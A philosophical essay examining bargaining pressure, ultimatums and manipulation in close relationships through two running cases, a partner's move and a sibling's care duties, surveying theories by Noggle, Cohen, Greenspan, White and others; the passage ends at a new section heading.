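The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can sometimes gain by losing the freedom to give way. If the fallbacks are 30 and 10, the man gains from any share above 30 and the woman from any share above 10. Nash's solution gives them 60 and 40, but both would also prefer many other splits to no deal. Suppose the man could irrevocably commit to accepting no less than 85, and she could see that he had. She would then have to choose between 15 and 10, and if she thought only of her own share she would take the 15.

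In the move case, he could do this by signing a contract for a job in his own city before they have finished talking. He could then tell her, truthfully, that he has to be there by September. He would not be threatening to leave if she refuses, since he is going whatever she says. She can come too or live alone. This is a safe bet for him because he knows she dreads living alone. With a partner who liked her own company, he would run a serious risk of moving by himself.

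The tactic works only if he makes a commitment he cannot undo and she learns of it before she has bound herself to something else. People who have lived together for years are hard to convince with anything less. If he only says that he could never be happy in her city, she may not believe him, because he once said the same about her cat.

She could use the tactic herself, so a poor fallback doesn't mean she has to lose. If she first signs a two-year contract with an employer in her own city, he must choose between giving way and being alone. In the example, she could hold out for nearly 70 points, since any deal that gives him more than 30 is better for him than no deal. But if he has also signed a contract that week, they both get their fallbacks, and hers is much worse. The partner with more to lose has more reason to avoid this gamble, and the other partner usually knows that.

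### Warnings, threats and ultimatums

The man might have said "Move with me or I'm leaving." The same words could be a warning or a threat. Roughly, a warning tells the other person what will happen anyway if she refuses, while a threat announces something the speaker would do to make her comply. The man is giving a warning if he cannot bear another winter in her city and would go whether or not telling her made any difference. He is making a threat if he would otherwise be content to stay and talks of leaving only to get her to agree.

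Patwardhan cites the philosopher Hallie Liberto's work on relationship ultimatums. Liberto argues that some ultimatums involve control that creates moral problems found only in intimate relationships. She says these problems vary with whether the ultimatum is a warning or a true threat, whether the speaker is certain that the partner will comply, and whether the speaker is sincere.

Certainty would matter because a man who doesn't know what his partner will say risks losing her. If he is sure that she will give in, he risks nothing, and what he presents as a choice is closer to an order. The better he knows her fears, the surer he can be. Sincerity matters because an insincere threat to leave is a bluff.

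The man's actual remark sets no condition, but it can be as effective as a warning and is harder to object to. If she accuses him of threatening to leave, he can truthfully say that he never mentioned leaving.

Even open threats to leave are sometimes permissible. Patwardhan reports that the philosopher Sarah Conly thinks a person may threaten to break up with a partner unless the partner changes, as long as the change bears on the health of the relationship and is not itself immoral. "Stop drinking or I'll go" passes this test easily. "Move to my city or I'll go" may also pass, since where a couple lives affects how they get on. But nearly everything couples argue about affects how they get on, so the test gives the more frightened partner little protection.

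Conly also says that people are vulnerable to their families and that this comes with having an emotional relationship. Patwardhan replies that it can be fine to hurt someone by telling her something important about how she has disappointed you, but that it is often wrong to hurt her by blaming her for something that was not wrong. The man in the move case doesn't blame his partner for anything, so this objection doesn't apply to him. The reply to Conly still holds, though. Closeness always brings some risk of being hurt, but it doesn't follow that the other person may use that risk however he likes.

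A sincere warning can also do harm. The philosopher Tom Dougherty imagines someone called Angry, who will lose control and smash another person's glasses unless allowed to pinch that person. Angry knows this and says so in advance. Although this is a sincere prediction, Dougherty counts it among the things that can invalidate a victim's consent.

Whether hard bargaining is wrong also depends on more than the amount of pressure. Dougherty compares two versions of a case in which a club owner is so short of money that he has to take whatever deal someone called Uncool offers him. Uncool's leverage is a boycott in one version and slander in the other. The owner is equally desperate in both and acts just as voluntarily. The difference seems to be that Uncool can legitimately threaten a boycott but not slander. On this view, hard bargaining is wrong when someone uses as leverage something he has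 no right to do, and a strong bargaining position isn't enough to make it wrong. That seems to favour the man in the move case, since people have a right to leave their partners.

### What the freedom to leave includes

The freedom to leave is more limited than it looks. Healey (2023), in *Breaking Up and the Value of Commitment*, discusses Jamie, who tells Fred, after fifteen years together, that she wants to break up. Jamie is doing more than reporting her feelings, since people sometimes break up with partners they still love. A break-up also changes what two people owe each other, which reporting a change of plan does not do. Someone who has promised to fetch you from the airport still owes you the lift after telling you that he doesn't intend to come.

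Healey concludes that breaking up is a normative power, an ability to change people's rights and duties by communicating the intention to change them. Promising and consenting are the standard examples. But Jamie's power is incomplete. If Fred falls seriously ill soon after the break-up and goes into hospital while his family is out of town, she still has a special duty to help him. This is true even if the break-up was friendly and caused him no pain that she has to make up for.

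A break-up immediately cancels some duties, such as buying a nice birthday present, and ends the couple's reasons to keep the relationship going. But on Healey's account, a duty of care remains for a time, and both partners gain a duty to disentangle their lives. Jamie might have to stay with friends for a while to give Fred some space, or talk with him about what went wrong. Betzler (2022), in *The Right to Associational Freedom and the Scope of Relationship-Dependent Duties*, similarly looks at several kinds of break-up to work out when duties to a partner justify limits on the freedom to end the relationship.

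This changes the woman's fallback in the move case. Her partner has no right to walk out one evening and never ring again, even if that is what she pictures. A decent separation would give her time to find a flatmate, and he would still have to help if she were in serious trouble. Suppose a separation like that would leave her with 20 points instead of 10, which would reduce his share from 60 to 55. He gets the extra 5 points only because she expects him to treat her worse than he has a right to. If he sees this and lets her go on believing it in order to win, he is deceiving her after all.

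Healey says he values his partner's staying partly because she could leave, and that he would value it less if she thought she was bound to stay. This supports the man to some extent, because it can't be wrong of him merely to have the option to leave or to let her know that he has it. But it also gives him a reason not to use her fear. If she stays because she is terrified of being alone, he can't take her staying as a sign that she wants to be with him.

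Commitment also affects when he may bring up the subject. According to Healey, committed partners have reasons to protect the relationship and work through its difficulties, and suggesting separation at the first sign of trouble would be inconsistent with that commitment. Disagreeing about where to live is a fairly ordinary kind of trouble. After a year of failed compromises, it would be reasonable for the man to say how he would cope alone, but much less so on the first evening. Healey adds that long-term partners may understand themselves to have joint authority over some decisions about their future, which counts against signing the job contract before telling her.

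Both partners are free to leave, but one may find it much harder to do so. For example, a woman with no income and two small children may have a far worse alternative to the marriage than her husband does. Besides money and children, Patwardhan mentions religious rules against divorce and the value of the relationship itself.

### Does fairness belong in love?

Some philosophers would object to describing this as the division of 100 points, because they think loving partners should not ask who gets how much. Sicilia (2026), in *Love, Fairness, and Sharing a Life*, calls them non-integrationists. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin found the view in Hume and Rousseau, who held that affection and shared interests make standards of justice irrelevant within a family. Others have said that a person who insists on her rights is admitting that warmer ties have failed. Sicilia also quotes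 a husband who resisted his wife's request to do more at home because he saw fairness as an abstraction "rudely imposed on love".

This view favors the partner with the better fallback. If the woman in the move case calls the arrangement unfair, it makes her look unloving, and if she says nothing, she gives in out of fear. Sicilia makes a related point about housework and emotional support. Research finds that women in heterosexual couples do much more of this work than men and get less leisure and support in return, and the belief that fairness doesn't matter in love helps couples avoid discussing the imbalance.

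Jean Hampton proposed that we test a relationship by asking whether both people could accept its benefits and burdens if they were self-interested parties to a contract. This test is useful against partners who rely on the other's generosity. It works less well against undercut bargaining, because a self-interested woman who dreads living alone would still dread it and might accept very poor terms. To protect her, we would have to specify what alternatives the imaginary parties have if they don't reach an agreement. Pauline Kleingeld suggests, more directly, that couples should see themselves as communities of justice as well as of love, so that one partner can say "it's my turn" and the other can be glad of the reminder.

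Sicilia thinks the two camps have mostly relied on opposing intuitions, and asks instead what makes an act a loving one. Some acts are possible only within a practice. A person swinging a bat alone at home can't get a base hit, for example, and betrayal requires a history of trust. Similarly, what counts as a loving act depends on the kind of relationship the couple have. A non-integrationist therefore has to claim that there is no possible kind of loving relationship in which the success of a loving act depends on fairness, and one counterexample would refute this.

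The counterexample is a couple who set out to share a life by living together, pooling their money and taking joint responsibility for chores and children. Sharing, in the ordinary approving sense, requires some regard for fairness. If two people agree to share a snack and one secretly takes most of it, the other can complain that they were supposed to be sharing. Sicilia argues that dividing things fairly is one of the ways such couples love each other.

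Sicilia's argument depends heavily on the word "share". A non-integrationist could object that people also share colds and office corridors, and that nobody has to be fair about those. But the argument needs only some couples to mean more than this when they talk of sharing their lives, and many obviously do. Its conclusion leaves room for other kinds of love and doesn't specify the correct standard of fairness, so it can't settle whether 60 and 40 is a fair split. But it does give the woman a reason to object to how they reached that split, because she thought they were deciding together while he was using something she had told him in confidence.

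The main rival to this ideal is selfless love. Harry Frankfurt described love as concern for the other person with no self-regarding motive or ulterior aim. If the man had loved his partner like that, he would never have used her dread, so both ideals count against what he did. They differ over what she can complain about. If love is purely selfless, she can complain that he doesn't care about her enough, but not that he took more than his share. And if only she loves selflessly, she is easy to press, because she gives full weight to his wishes and none to her own.

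Defenders of selfless love may object that Sicilia leaves no room for sacrifice, which many people regard as the clearest proof of love. Sicilia answers that we admire a sacrifice most when the partner is reluctant to accept it and would do the same in return. John Tomasi similarly argued that a person can be generous in giving up a right only if she had the right to begin with. So the woman gives her partner something if she moves because she wants him to have the life he hopes for and could comfortably have said no, but not if she moves out of fear, even though he ends up in the same city.

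Non-integrationists point out that constant bookkeeping would be a miserable way to live. Sicilia replies that couples who are used to being fair seldom have to think about it, much as fluent speakers seldom think about grammar. But couples need to talk to reach that point. Research Sicilia cites finds that heterosexual couples drift towards traditional divisions of labour unless they discuss the matter explicitly, even when both partners believe in equality.

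For the couple in the move case, the order of the discussion matters too. If he is not going to leave her over this, he can say so before they start comparing cities. Then, if they can't agree, they will spend another year together in her city, with him complaining about it, and her fear of living alone gives him no advantage. If he might leave, she needs to know that, but he can tell her when he isn't trying to win an argument.

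## Are these kinds of pressure manipulation?

The man in the move case told his partner something true that was likely to frighten her, and many people would call that manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its article on the ethics of manipulation with ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation. One is to focus someone's attention on something she fears about an option and heighten that fear until she changes her mind. The list also includes nagging, sulking and guilt trips, but nothing on it looks much like a brother letting a care-home place go.

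Some writers on moral blackmail nonetheless call it manipulation. Keller says that fiduciaries can be targets of a distinctive kind of moral manipulation. Lai (2024), in *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons*, a paper about protesters who use their own bodies as obstacles, assumes that moral blackmail is manipulative. Colburn (2025), in *Moral Blackmail*, instead treats it as a kind of forced action. Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation, so we have to test the two cases against the competing definitions.

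### Getting around reason

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason altogether would rightly exclude rational persuasion, but it would also exclude almost everything that relatives do to each other. The woman in the move case, for example, thought about it overnight before she agreed. Subliminal advertising would fit the definition if it worked as well as people imagine.

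A more popular version requires only that the influence be hidden. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed that manipulation is influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects, as when a surgeon quotes a 90 per cent survival rate because a 10 per cent fatality rate would put the patient off. It fits families less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that peer pressure and nagging are rather hard to miss, though people commonly count both as manipulation. The man's partner heard what he said, and the sister knew why she was clearing out her spare room, so the pressure on them was not hidden.

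Alan Strudler suggested a narrower test, by which someone manipulates a person if he changes her behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. In the care case, the brother manipulated his sister by this test if a week's warning would have let her find another place, since his plan then depended on her ignorance. The test doesn't show that he did if every home nearby was full, because he could have kept her informed throughout and got the same result. It would be odd if whether he manipulated her depended on the number of vacancies in local care homes.

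Gregory Whitfield defines a manipulator as someone who tries to get another person to do what he thinks she does not want to do, by methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. Both men fit this definition. The brother can say that he forgot about the bookings, and the other man can say that he never mentioned leaving. But deniability affects the quarrel afterwards more than the pressure itself. If the brother had admitted everything on the telephone, his sister would have been no freer to refuse. A teenager who nags for a new phone cannot deny what he is doing, but nagging still seems manipulative.

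Joseph Raz thought that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but perverts how she reaches decisions. The brother instead took away two of his sister's options and left her way of deciding unchanged.

Moti Gorin holds that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, so a manipulator does not have to bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. Suppose an estate agent gives a buyer sound arguments for a house, but only because this buyer responds to them, and would have used bad arguments on someone else. The buyer reasons well, but the agent does not care whether the buyer has good reason to buy. The man in the move case resembles the agent if he said what he thought would work and did not care whether it was relevant.

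The brother's case is harder to classify. He already wanted his sister to take their father in when there was no need for it, so his aim did not depend on whether she had a reason to do it. But he then made sure that she had a conclusive reason, and she acted on it.

Massimo Renzo's account comes closer to describing the brother. According to Renzo, manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons rather than switching it off. The brother does this, since his plan relies on his sister's ability to work out what she ought to do. But Renzo also requires that the manipulator try to make the target either fail to do what she has reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The sister does the right thing because her father needs a bed, which is the right reason.

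### Tricking someone into a mistake

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) began with varied cases, including lying, tempting, insinuating and conditioning. In one, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Noggle asked what such cases have in common, and what is wrong with the ones that involve no deception.

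His answer to the first question was that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Iago, in *Othello*, is a manipulator on this account because he leads Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions.

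The man in the move case didn't give his partner a false belief, but he may have misdirected her attention, depending on how relevant an empty flat was to the choice between two cities. If staying in her city would really have ended the relationship, she had good reason to think about living alone, and in a way he helped her by bringing it up. But in the case as told, he had no settled plan to leave, so he turned her attention to a prospect that might never arise. On Noggle's account, that is manipulation if he was trying to do it.

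Defenders of this approach disagree about what counts as a fault. Noggle and Claudia Mills go by what the manipulator regards as faulty, while Jason Hanna uses an objective standard. If the man sincerely believes that his partner has been underrating how bad life alone would be, then as he sees it he was correcting her, even if he was wrong. Anne Barnhill adds that the fault must be of a kind that typically does not serve the target's self-interest, or probably does not in the circumstances. This is hard to judge if the woman might well be happier in his city.

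None of these doubts arises in the care case. The sister correctly believes that her father has nowhere to go. She is alarmed, as anyone should be, and she is attending to the person who matters most. According to Mills, a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, but the brother gave his sister an excellent reason. On any of these accounts, he did not manipulate her.

### Pressure short of coercion

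A third approach treats manipulation as a kind of pressure. Faden, Beauchamp and King place cases such as a patient taking a drug to please his doctor between persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which is overwhelmingly difficult to resist. Joel Feinberg similarly ranked ways of getting people to act, from physical compulsion down to simple requests, with manipulation towards the gentler end. Marcia Baron and Allen Wood have also described manipulation that works by pressure. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of these writers regard pressure as only one form of manipulation.

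The move case belongs in the middle of the scale, since the man made it harder for his partner to refuse without making it impossible, but the care case has no obvious place. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver said that pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them. A rational but selfish sister could easily resist by hanging up the telephone, but a decent one could not. If moral reasons count as incentives, the pressure on her is too strong to be mere manipulation, although her brother threatened nothing. If only disadvantages to herself count, there is hardly any pressure. The scale works for doctors who frown and friends who sulk because they make refusal unpleasant, whereas the brother made it morally wrong to refuse.

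Colburn's label avoids this problem. Saying that the brother forced his sister to act describes her position accurately. But he may also have manipulated her, unless the same act can't be both forcing and manipulation.

Noggle's 2025 theory covers both tricks and pressure. Philosophers use the word "akrasia" for acting against one's own better judgement. A parent does this if he buys the phone to stop the nagging while thinking that he shouldn't. Noggle also counts akrasia as a mistake, so he can say that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. On this theory, the woman in the move case was manipulated if she still thought, when she agreed, that they would do better to stay. The sister acts on her better judgement, so again her brother has not manipulated her. But it isn't clear that people who give in to pressure are always akratic. A parent with a deadline may sensibly decide that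 an hour's peace is worth the price of a phone.

### Playing on a weakness

Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper is one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation, and it fits bargaining over a partner's fears better than most later ones. Rudinow first proposed that people manipulate by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist, so his final definition mentions only deception and playing on a weakness. He also wrote that manipulators rely on some privileged insight into the target's personality. The man in the move case had that insight because his partner had confided in him.

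It is less clear that the brother played on a weakness. His plan worked because his sister is conscientious, and it seems perverse to call that a weakness. Rudinow's word "supposed" helps a little, because it makes the test how the manipulator sees the trait. A brother who thinks his sister gives in too easily is playing on a supposed weakness. A brother who admires her reliability and uses it anyway apparently is not, although he leaves her in the same position.

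Patricia Greenspan observed in 2003 that any of the standard virtues can help one person leave another with no morally acceptable alternative. In one of her examples, colleagues want to deny a woman tenure without being seen to criticise her, so they appoint another woman, known for her high academic standards, to chair the committee. The chair may see what they are doing, approve of her own standards and agree with them about the candidate, but she can still resent serving as their puppet.

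Greenspan thinks that manipulation is partly coercion and partly deception, and so does not fit squarely into either category. When the target has a complaint, it is about unfair terms of social exchange, something like price-fixing. The manipulator has taken more than a fair share of power over the situation in which the target chooses, by deception or other means. Greenspan uses this account to explain what is wrong with manipulation when it is wrong, not to define it. The account applies easily to the brother, who took sole charge of a decision that was partly his sister's.

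Greenspan describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as the alternative to an even worse one, so that his staff have to treat him as a benefactor. They may know what he is doing, but they can't easily challenge it because the real terms are not open for discussion. The move case is similar. The man and his partner are in effect trading her city for his companionship. If he had said so, she could have told him it was a shabby trade. Because he hasn't, she has to be the one to bring up leaving, and he can act surprised when she does.

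Baron focuses instead on the manipulator's character. She treats manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in influencing others, whether in degree, means, timing or purpose. The opposite vice is doing too little, such as letting a drunken guest drive home. Both men seem to have gone too far, but a robber also goes too far, as does a friend who keeps arguing after you have asked him to stop. Baron's account therefore explains what manipulators have in common but doesn't distinguish them from other people who interfere too much.

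Baron later argued that a manipulator need not intend to lead anyone astray. He need only aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it, and he may not even be aware of having that aim. The man in the move case might honestly deny that he meant to frighten anybody, but on Baron's view this would not clear him of manipulation.

Some philosophers have given up on finding a condition that every case of manipulation must meet. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation has several typical features, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. Shlomo Cohen (2025) has a theory of this kind, in which an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles the clearest cases. His features include getting into the target's head, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, effects she does not want, and departing from what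 one would expect in the situation. The move case has most of these. The brother's conduct was unwelcome, unexpected and far from transparent, but he had little need to get into his sister's head, because he only had to know that she would not leave an old man without a bed.

| Account | Did the brother manipulate his sister? | Did the man manipulate his partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No. She can see what is moving her. | Probably not. She heard the remark and can guess its purpose. |
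| Deliberate failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Unclear. He invented the need, but she responds to a real one. | Yes, if he simply said what would work. |
| Trickery (Noggle) | No. Her beliefs are true and her concern is fitting. | Yes, if he meant to draw her attention away from what mattered. |
| Pressure short of coercion (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | Unclear. Refusing would be easy but wrong. | Yes. He made refusing harder but not impossible. |
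| Induced mistakes, including akrasia (Noggle's later theory) | No. She acts on her own better judgement. | Yes, if she gave in against her judgement or misjudged what mattered. |
| Playing on a supposed weakness (Rudinow) | Yes, if he sees her conscience as a weak spot. | Yes. He used a fear she had confided. |
| Excess in influencing others (Baron) | Yes. He decided for both of them. | Yes, if he went further than the discussion called for. |
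| Unfair power over another's choice (Greenspan) | Yes. He left her one decent option. | Yes. He kept the real terms off the table. |
| Resemblance to clear cases (Cohen) | To some extent. | To a large extent. |

### The sister who reasons well

The brother arguably did more to his sister than the man did to his partner, but the man more readily counts as a manipulator under most of these theories, because they define manipulation in terms of damage to the target's thinking. A theorist who accepts such a definition must either say that Keller misuses the word or find another sense in which the sister was manipulated.

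In Keller's definition, the blackmailer manipulates the target's circumstances, which suggests an answer. An example from Rudinow shows how this might work. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist on duty isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in on those grounds. It seems right to say that the malingerer manipulated them both, the officer by changing what he believed and the psychiatrist by changing what she had to do.

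Political scientists recognise this second kind of manipulation. William Riker called it "heresthetic". His examples include gerrymandering and the amendments that legislators attach to a bill to make it fail. Mills, however, prefers to keep the word "manipulation" for morally problematic ways of altering how a choice looks to the person making it. On her usage, the malingerer manipulated only the police officer.

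The line between changing someone's situation and changing her mind is hard to draw, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. This changes only Othello's surroundings, but Iago does it to mislead him. Emotional blackmail is also hard to classify. A man who will withdraw his friendship if a woman refuses has changed her options, since she can no longer refuse and keep him as a friend, but he also works on her feelings at least as directly as Iago works on Othello's.

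Changing someone's circumstances is also not enough on its own to count as manipulation. If a neighbour parks across your drive to make you take the bus, and you take it, he has got his way, but people would normally say he obstructed you rather than manipulated you. The brother's plan went further because it depended on his sister's own judgement of what she owed their father.

The same is true of an example that Lai adapts from Keller. Someone wants to go on holiday without his dog, and you have refused to look after it. He leaves it on your doorstep, knowing you believe it is wrong to let a dog die. He has hidden nothing from you and told you no lies. Your reasoning is sound, and you end up looking after the dog. Lai says such a plan works because the target cares about what morality demands, so morality seems to benefit the person who behaved badly.

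Oddly, Lai also treats an appeal to moral reasoning as a point in favour of some protesters. In Queensland, members of the group Stop Adani locked themselves to train tracks so that coal trains could not run without endangering them. Lai argues that these activists showed the company more respect than a coercer would, because they presented it with a moral question as well as a cost. But the man with the dog presented you with a moral question too. If he is a manipulator, engaging someone's moral reasoning does not rule out manipulating her. Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, argue more generally that some manipulation uses the victim's reasoning instead of interfering with it.

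Lai distinguishes the protesters from the dog owner by whether the target already had a duty to do what was demanded. Assuming that the company already ought to stop shipping coal, the activists only gave it another reason to stop, rather than making a permissible act wrong. Lai adds that protesters should put only themselves at risk and use means proportionate to their goal. On this view, the brother in the care case is a blackmailer, because his sister was free to prefer the care home until he gave up the place. The brother who has nursed their father for ten years, and stops so that his sister will take a turn, probably isn't. If she already ought to have been taking a turn, he only gave her another reason to do it.

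In the care case, the brother seems to have manipulated his sister much as the malingerer manipulated the psychiatrist, using her conscience where the malingerer used the hospital's rules. Telling the police officer the truth would have freed him to take the malingerer home. Knowing the truth didn't help the psychiatrist, and it wouldn't help the sister. The woman in the move case is somewhere between the officer and the sister. Greenspan says that another person's agitation looks less threatening once you know he staged it. Similarly, the woman could discount her partner's remark once she saw why he had made it, but she would still dread living alone.

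A defender of the trickery account could answer that this is another sense of the word, as in a pilot manipulating the controls of a plane. That answer seems hasty, because a pilot doesn't rely on a lever to think, whereas the brother's plan could only work on someone who understood what was at stake and cared about it. Still, if Noggle and Keller do mean different things by "manipulation", they can both be right about the sister.

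### Does a manipulator have to deceive?

Neither man lied, so neither would be a manipulator if all manipulation involves deception. Radim Bělohrad defends that view, arguing that manipulators always hide their true intentions and so deceive the target by giving them a false belief about the manipulator's state of mind. The sister may well have assumed that the bookings fell through by accident, so perhaps her brother deceived her about that, even though he had told her nothing false about their father.

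Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, rejects both steps of Bělohrad's argument. Against the first, he describes people who see exactly what someone is doing to them and still give in. For example, a mother asks how her daughter can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her, when "this" is trivial and none of the mother's business. The daughter sees through the tactic, but it still works on her.

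Cohen takes another example from Barnhill. Two parents have agreed that they alone decide where the family goes on holiday. While they are discussing a camping trip that only one of them wants, that parent calls out to ask the children who would like to go. The children cheer, and the other parent correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. Nobody has made a mistake or believed anything false. If this is a clear case of manipulation, as Cohen thinks, it is a problem for trickery accounts even if moral blackmail is set aside. The camping parent did roughly what the brother did in the care case by letting the bookings lapse, though more quickly and with much lower stakes.

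Bělohrad replies that open "manipulation" is really coercion. Cohen answers with examples of seduction. If every open seduction were coercion, an adulterer could escape all blame by proving that somebody had openly tempted him. Cohen also imagines a wife who seduces her husband so that he will stay at home. The husband realises that he benefits from seeming about to leave, so he starts pretending that he needs to go out. She realises what he is doing and carries on anyway. They are manipulating each other, but it would be strange to say that they are coercing each other.

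This answer is convincing for seduction and flattery, which offer people something pleasant, but less convincing for moral blackmail. We partly excuse people who act because every alternative was wrong, whereas we don't excuse an adulterer because he was tempted. If taking her father in meant the sister had to break a promise to a friend, the friend ought to blame the brother. So Colburn's description of the action as forced remains plausible for the care case, even if Cohen is right about the other cases.

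Cohen disputes Bělohrad's second step, arguing that people can keep their intentions to themselves without deceiving anyone. In one example, Nicole's neighbour Isaac is recovering from a stroke and feels worthless. She needs a shelf and could buy one, but she asks Isaac to build it because he used to be proud of his carpentry. He thinks she wants his help, but her real purpose is to help him. Cohen calls this manipulation but not deception, because Nicole did need a shelf and neighbours do not owe each other a full account of their motives. Nicole did deceive Isaac on the broader definition, which counts intentionally causing any false belief as deception. But Cohen doesn't need this example to show that some manipulation involves no deception, because the daughter and the camping parent had no false beliefs about anyone's intentions.

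Cohen grants that withholding information can deceive people who clearly expect to be told it. Siblings and partners expect to be told much more than neighbours do. If the sister asks why the bookings lapsed and her brother talks vaguely about a busy week, he is deceiving her. The man in the move case would be doing the same if he said he had no particular reason for mentioning how he would cope. But both kinds of pressure work without these evasions.

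Deception doesn't always involve manipulation either, according to Cohen. Suppose a grumpy man knows the way to the market but tells a passer-by that he doesn't, just to avoid a conversation. He is lying, but he has no interest in how the passer-by thinks and no plan to use him. Manipulators have to pay attention to the people they manipulate, which helps explain why someone close to you, who has had years to study you, can be so good at it.

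### What depends on the label

Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation can make consent invalid. If the same is true between partners, and the man's remark was manipulative, the woman's agreement to move is open to question. Most people also hear "manipulative" as a criticism, so describing his remark that way puts him under some obligation to explain himself. If manipulation need not involve deception, it isn't enough for him to answer that everything he said was true.

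Calling the man a manipulator does not prove that he acted wrongly. Cohen argues in his 2025 book that manipulation is not typically bad, since people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. If manipulation were wrong by definition, we would have to show that the man had wronged his partner before we could call him a manipulator, and the word would add nothing to the case against him. Wood objects to such definitions because he thinks moral argument goes better when words like "coercion" and "manipulation" describe facts about a situation that can then give us reasons to condemn it. Keller's definition of moral blackmail, which includes the word "wrongful", is open to the same objection.

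The two women have serious complaints whether or not anyone agrees to call the men manipulators. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Even without accepting that view, we can follow Barnhill's practical advice to identify the feature of the influence that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. The sister can object that her brother decided without her, and the other woman can object that her partner used what she had confided.

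## When is such pressure wrong, and why?

The sister and the woman in the move case may be complaining of the same wrong or of two different ones. To find out, we need an explanation of what makes this kind of pressure wrong that doesn't also condemn acceptable pressure. People also make refusal harder, usually without doing anything wrong, when they remind a friend of a promise, admit that they need help, tell a partner who drinks that they will leave, or bargain hard with someone whose position is as strong as theirs.

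The amount of pressure can't be what makes it wrong, as Dougherty's case of the club owner suggested. White, in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, compares two supervisors who want an employee's reports by the end of the day. One threatens to sack him, and the other to slash his tyres. Only the second threat is impermissible, even though the employee would probably find it easier to resist.

### Taking over someone else's decision

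One explanation is that the person applying pressure takes control of a decision that belongs to the target. This is too vague as it stands, because anyone who changes my circumstances affects my decisions. As White points out, threats mostly work by giving people new reasons, and responding to new reasons is what people do when they decide freely.

The fact that the brother took away an option doesn't by itself explain why he acted wrongly either. White imagines someone who would like to sit at a bar and stay dry. Another customer could prevent this by threatening to pour beer over her head if she sits down, or by taking the last stool. Either way she can't both sit and stay dry, but she can complain only about the threat. Similarly, if another family had taken the last place in the care home, the sister would have been no better off, but she could hardly have blamed them.

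White's own explanation is about responsibility. A mugger ought to make sure that she doesn't shoot anybody. When she threatens to shoot a passer-by unless he hands over his wallet, she refuses to make sure of this herself and leaves him to prevent the shooting by paying. She is still responsible for what she does, and she is to blame if she fires. But to get his money, she has given him a responsibility that he should never have had.

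This argument has to be extended to cover the brother, because he made no threat. The extended version has three premises. The first is that he shared the responsibility for making sure their father had somewhere to go. The second is that he dropped it so that his sister would have to take it on and do what he wanted. The third is that dropping your own responsibility in order to control what someone does wrongs that person. If all three are true, he wronged his sister, apart from any wrong he did to their father.

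Some readers will doubt that a mugger's victim becomes responsible for whether the mugger shoots him. White answers with a version in which the mugger threatens a bystander instead. A victim who kept his wallet without a thought for the bystander would be open to criticism, even though the mugger would be mainly to blame. The care case already has this form, since the father will suffer if the sister refuses. So the most doubtful step in White's account is fairly hard to dispute in cases of moral blackmail.

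The brother's willingness to leave an old man without a bed would wrong their father, but it doesn't explain his sister's complaint. White makes the same objection to Vinit Haksar, who held that threats are wrong because the people who make them are ready to do something wrong. If Gray threatens to hurt Blue unless Black reveals a secret, Gray's readiness to hurt Blue may wrong Blue, but Black also has a complaint, because Gray is using the danger to Blue to control what Black does.

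The explanation also accounts for why it matters who gives the sister the news. White says that a threat to do wrong deprives its target of "deliberative security", the ability to consider an option without having to ask whether choosing it will lead someone else to act wrongly. But nobody can have a simple right to this, because an honest warning can take it away too. If you tell me that Ralph will probably punch anyone who mentions his nose, I have to watch what I say, but you have done me a favour. A hospital nurse could have told the sister, in her brother's exact words, that nobody else would take their father. The sister would have been just as stuck, but the nurse would have done nothing wrong. Her brother, however, was treating his own refusal as one more fact about the situation, which he can't honestly do while accepting that their father is his responsibility too.

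The brother's purpose also matters. In an example by Bernard Williams, Pedro will kill twenty villagers unless Jim kills one of them himself. Pedro doesn't care which Jim chooses. White suggests that Pedro doesn't wrong Jim in quite the usual way, because he isn't trying to override Jim's reasons in favour of his own wishes. Suppose the brother had let the bookings lapse out of laziness, and didn't mind whether his sister took their father in or found him another home. She would have had as much to do, and he would have let her down badly, but he wouldn't have been pressing her to do anything in particular.

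The brother who has nursed their father for ten years is rightly judged more favourably. He has done more than his share, so when he gives three months' notice, he is giving up a responsibility that was already partly his sister's.

The move case is much harder to fit into White's account. The account covers ordinary blackmail, as when Red finds out that Gold is having an affair and demands money to keep quiet. Telling Gold's spouse would hurt both Gold and the spouse, so Red ought to consider whether the harm is justified. By naming a price, Red lets Gold's willingness to pay decide the matter instead. But the man in the move case named no price and set no condition, and it is hard to see what responsibility he dropped by saying he would manage well without her.

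### Profiting from dependence

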